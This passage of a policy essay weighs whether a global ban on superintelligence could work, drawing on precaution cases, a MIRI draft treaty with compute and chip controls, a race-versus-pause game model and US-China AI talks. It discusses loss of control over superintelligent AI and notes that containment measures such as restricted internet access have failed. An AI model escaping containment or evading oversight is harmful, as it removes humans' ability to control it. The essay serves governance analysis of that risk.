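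The restrictions kept most modified crops out of European fields, but it is harder to say whether they prevented any harm. Hansen and Tickner put modified organisms among the 32 unsettled cases. Their colleagues were more worried, and in a passage from the same volume, quoted by the Nature Institute, they described weak safety standards for these crops as possibly "a late lessons case in the making", comparable to asbestos. Farmers in the Americas have grown modified crops since the 1990s without the ecological ruin that Taleb and colleagues feared. Taleb would answer that years without disaster prove little about rare disasters, but those years do count against the more ordinary fears about health.

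Europeans could watch this experience because the restrictions were not worldwide. A global ban on superintelligence would leave no country to learn from. That is unavoidable if the first mistake could kill everyone, but evidence against the ban would therefore be slow to appear.

Berg points out that countries that forbid modified food accept medicines made with the same techniques. Medicines do not spread pollen, but their benefits are also more obvious. Patients know what they would lose if a drug disappeared, while European shoppers have plenty of ordinary food and would hardly notice slightly cheaper bread. This may explain why the restrictions have lasted longer than the evidence for them would suggest. Superintelligence is more like the crops than the medicines, because no patient yet depends on it. Voters might therefore put little pressure on a government to lift a ban, even after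 the reasons for it had weakened.

### Europe and the United States

The disputes over crops and hormones make Europe look more cautious than the United States. In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel argues that this is now generally true, but that the United States used to be stricter.

In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) found that neither was more precautionary overall, and that which one was more precautionary depended on the risk. They considered five explanations: the merits of each case, political systems, public perceptions, trade protection and legal systems. None explained the whole pattern. Majone's suspicion that governments use precaution to protect their own industries may be right about beef, but it cannot explain every case.

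Famous examples are a poor way to settle this, because each side of the debate can choose ones that suit it. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead took 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated them since 1970. It found no significant difference on average over the whole period, though Europe had become modestly stricter relative to the United States since about 1990. This partly supports Vogel, but the shift was much smaller than one would expect from the quarrels over food. *The Reality of Precaution*, which Wiener later co-edited, also concludes that Europe and the United States are each cautious about some risks and relaxed about others.

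Sunstein's theory predicts this, since he thought no society could be very cautious about everything. It also suggests that the principle's legal status matters less than its supporters and opponents suppose. The European Union has the principle in its treaty and the United States has no equivalent general rule, yet overall they have been about equally strict. Advocates of a ban on AI would probably gain little by persuading a government to adopt the precautionary principle in general, and would have to persuade it that AI in particular calls for precaution.

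### Which features of the successful halt AI shares

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments worked partly because few people had to agree to it, and the scientists who called for it would have to stop their own work. Paul Berg, who led the call, thought this gave them credibility that outsiders would have lacked. The ETC Group was an outsider when it called for a moratorium on nanomaterials in 2003. AI is closer to the 1974 case in one way, because only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, and some of their leaders now want to slow down.

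The greatest difference between recombinant DNA research and AI is the money involved. Recombinant DNA had no practical application when the scientists met at Asilomar, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and rivals. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies in biology, and predicted "acrimony and policy stagnation". Many of those controversies involved economic interests or deep ethical disagreement, and AI involves both. The AI laboratories' refusal to pause for six months in 2023 suggests that he was right about voluntary halts, but it is weaker evidence about halts enforced by law.

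Good substitutes also make a mistaken ban less harmful. Food companies that could not use radiation could still rely on hygiene. Japan's only substitute for nuclear power was more expensive fuel, and people died. If less capable AI can supply most of the benefits expected from superintelligence, a narrow ban would be more like the restrictions on irradiated food. A ban on all advanced AI would be more like Japan's nuclear shutdown, except that many of the things people would lose have no substitute yet.

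AI also lacks an obvious counterpart to the weakened bacteria of 1975. Those bacteria let scientists continue the work more safely, so the halt could end without anyone settling how dangerous the original experiments were. AI researchers can restrict a system's internet access and monitor its behavior, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that such barriers can fail. A reliable containment method would do more to make an AI moratorium temporary than any expiry date set in law.

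Officials would also need to notice if a ban was doing harm. The swine flu programme was stopped within months because doctors reported the patients who fell ill. In Japan, nobody could tell from a death certificate that someone had died because electricity was too expensive, and economists had to estimate the number years later. If a ban on AI delayed a cure, the deaths would be even harder to count, because nobody would know which cure had been delayed or when it would have arrived.

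## Would a ban on AI development lower the danger?

The biologists who halted some of their experiments in 1974 could count on one another to comply, but the states that would have to ban superintelligence don't trust one another, and each would suspect the others of developing it in secret. Steel's consistency requirement is that a precaution must not create the kind of danger that justified it, so advocates of a ban also have to show that the ban would work.

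A ban could lower the danger without working perfectly. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if companies develop it openly, and a 30 per cent chance if somebody evades a ban and builds it, because that project would be secret and hurried. Suppose also that the ban adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in other ways, such as a war over enforcement. The ban then lowers the danger as long as the chance of evasion is below 30 per cent. But that chance grows the longer the ban lasts. At 1 per cent a year it passes 30 per cent after 36 years, and at 5 per cent a year it does so after seven. A ban that lasted longer would still be worthwhile only if researchers had used the time to make superintelligence safer.

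### The proposed international agreement

The most detailed plan is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The two countries would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers knew how to control superintelligence, which might take decades. People could keep using the AI they already had.

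The main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the technical body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as medical technology |
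| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the American bill would pause development, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find and collect the chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They would then update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might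 show whether somebody was training a new model or only running an existing one.

Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group of chips would therefore be fairly harmless if training methods stayed the same. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors.

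The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, although its drafters call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. If one of these countries still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt the project.

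### Weaknesses that the drafters admit

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not currently want such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages. They also worry that someone will find a way to make AI more capable without large training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone provided about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and another such discovery could come with little warning.

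Countries would also keep their chips. A country that decided to leave the agreement could start training at once, and others would have little time to stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters chose the more permissive version because it preserves the use of existing AI and seemed more politically acceptable.

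They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. That judgement may already be out of date, because they assumed that no existing system was dangerous merely to run. If somebody had already trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people used it, which would be more intrusive than controlling training. If Amodei is right that such AI already exists, a treaty that doesn't restrict the use of today's models may be too weak.

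### Why rival states might agree to stop

Critics of a ban often say that no state would accept one, because a state that stopped would give its rivals the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when stopping would be in a state's own interest.

Their model has two states, each of which chooses once whether to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first. But a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that wins after pausing runs no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and, in a winner-takes-all contest, 0 to the loser. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, so a C of 5 means that losing control would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good.

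A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival when:

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 - s)] × (1 - e⁻ᴮ) × P - 1

Here W is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes all), s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, which is (1 - s) divided by a parameter for technological uncertainty. If that parameter is 0.1, B is 1.5. For two equally capable states, P is 0.5 and the threshold is about 1.6.

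The table gives a state's expected payoff when C is 5. For example, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82 per cent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 - 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08.

| The state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | -0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | -0.33 |

When C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state prefers to do what the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the result depends on what each state expects of the other. Below that range, both states race. Above it, a state would pause even if its rival were racing.

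These are low thresholds for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction. But a laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a leader. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. So convincing Washington of the danger would not be enough if Beijing was less afraid.

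A more serious difficulty is that a state that "pauses" in the model can still win. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. Pausing in this sense is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a ban. If a pausing state stopped development altogether, a rival that raced would be certain to win. The chance of catastrophe would then be 15 per cent whether or not the first state raced, and stopping would only lose that state its own chance of winning, so it would do better to race however terrible the catastrophe.

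A mutual halt can still hold under this change. If each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, it does best to keep to the halt when C is above about 2.3. So the model gives some support to an agreement between rivals, but very little to one country stopping alone. Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the state of the industry in 2025. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

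Roussel and colleagues list several things their model omits: real states choose repeatedly, there are more than two of them, a loser might go on to build its own system, and politicians want to win the next election. The model also has no inspectors, though a mutual halt is stable only if each side can tell that the other has stopped. C is what leaders believe, which may be far from the truth. The evidence that leaders are becoming more afraid is mostly from 2023 and 2024, when 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI and several founded safety institutes. It includes polls of the American public, but nothing comparable about the people who would make the decision.

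### Dangers that a ban might create

Secret development is the most obvious danger. At half its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year, so about 6,400 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. At 2025 prices they would cost about $200 million, which many governments could afford. Scher and colleagues reply that AI chips come from a few manufacturers, that large secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025, and that whistleblowers would expose some projects. These are good reasons to start early, but they are less reassuring about a government that has several years to hide chips. The drafters admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

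A ban would also favour whoever broke it. If only careful developers stop, careless ones will build the first superintelligent system. The drafters reply that the agreement must cover every country and that its members must be willing to enforce it. But sabotaging or bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. The agreement puts diplomacy and sanctions first, and its drafters expect a believable threat to disable a facility to deter most attempts to break the ban. They may be right, but the threat will work only if a government is prepared to carry it out.

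Enforcement would give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power. Their inspectors could read the code and data behind any medium-sized training run in a member country, and each government could veto the technical body's decisions. Officials would also monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence would be far worse for freedom, because one to ten people might control it. The safeguards they suggest are narrow legal powers, openness, and supervision by several countries.

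Their reply depends on someone being able to control superintelligence, which they elsewhere say nobody knows how to do. They can consistently fear both that a few people will control it and that nobody will, since either might happen, but both cannot happen with the same system. They also compare a ban with an unrestricted race. Someone who prefers pacing or strict licensing could say that these would require less surveillance than a ban and still reduce the chance that a few people gain control.

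The last danger is a sudden jump in capability when the ban ends. If chipmakers doubled the world's computing power every year during a five-year ban, developers could train with 32 times as much when it ended. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the combined effect would be equivalent to nearly 7,800 times as much computing power. People would then have months to deal with changes that might otherwise have taken years.

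The agreement's limits on research would remove most of that jump if they worked. The technical body could also raise the training limits gradually, and Scher and colleagues suggest that development should resume in a single project under international supervision. This is a convincing answer if governments end the ban on purpose. But if the agreement collapses in a dispute, nobody will be supervising, and every country will have a reason to use its chips as fast as it can.

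### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The drafters modelled much of their text on arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The world has survived these failures, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, it might not survive a single such failure of an AI ban.

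Chemical weapons are a more encouraging case in some ways. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The convention also allows inspections at short notice, as the AI agreement would.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for well over a decade after joining. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory, and a small culture can grow into a large one.

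Few factories can make AI chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably check most of the limits on training. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons. The knowledge behind AI is harder to inspect, as with biological weapons, because a better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics and a trained model is a file that someone can copy. The agreement relies on research limits to keep the chip limits meaningful, but inspectors mostly can't check the research limits.

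States have occasionally given up a weapon before using it. An international protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people, but it does not stop a country from testing them. Blinding lasers also offered armies much less than superintelligence seems to offer governments.

### The talks between the United States and China

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They left unclear which incidents would count, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that future talks might cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other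 private groups. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Even a warning channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would each first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

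In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting mentions this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

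On 20 November, a day after rejecting "globalist regulation", Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that thinks its lead protects it has a strong reason to refuse to halt AI development.

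Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an AI safety pact at the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, the Greek site enikos.gr's summary of Politico's reporting.

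These talks fit the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, in which governments build confidence by sharing information. None of the talks is about stopping AI development.

### What would show that a ban can be enforced

Governments could test the most important parts of a ban before adopting it. The United States and China could each declare a few data centres and let the other's inspectors try to work out whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. If the inspectors were usually right and learned no military or commercial secrets, the ban's main method of verification would look much more practical.

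Governments could also test whether hidden chips can be found. One could conceal a few thousand on its own territory and ask a team with access to sales records, electricity data and satellite pictures to locate them. The team would have to be very good, because if the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, losing track of one in a thousand would leave 10,000 unaccounted for, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

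The limits on research are the hardest to test in advance, but once they were in force, inspectors could partly measure their effect by comparing the models that developers trained legally each year. If new models stopped getting better for the same amount of computation, the limits would probably be working, at least for research done openly. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling each year to a third of its level the year before, the ban would remain effective for only a few more years. The same would be true if a dangerous system ran well on an ordinary home computer, because inspectors could not keep track of all the machines.

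The incident channel may provide the earliest evidence of whether the two governments can trust each other's word. If one told its rival about an embarrassing accident before the rival found out, the rival would have some reason to believe its later declarations about chips. If either concealed an accident on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face, its rival would be foolish to believe its assurances that it had no secret laboratory.
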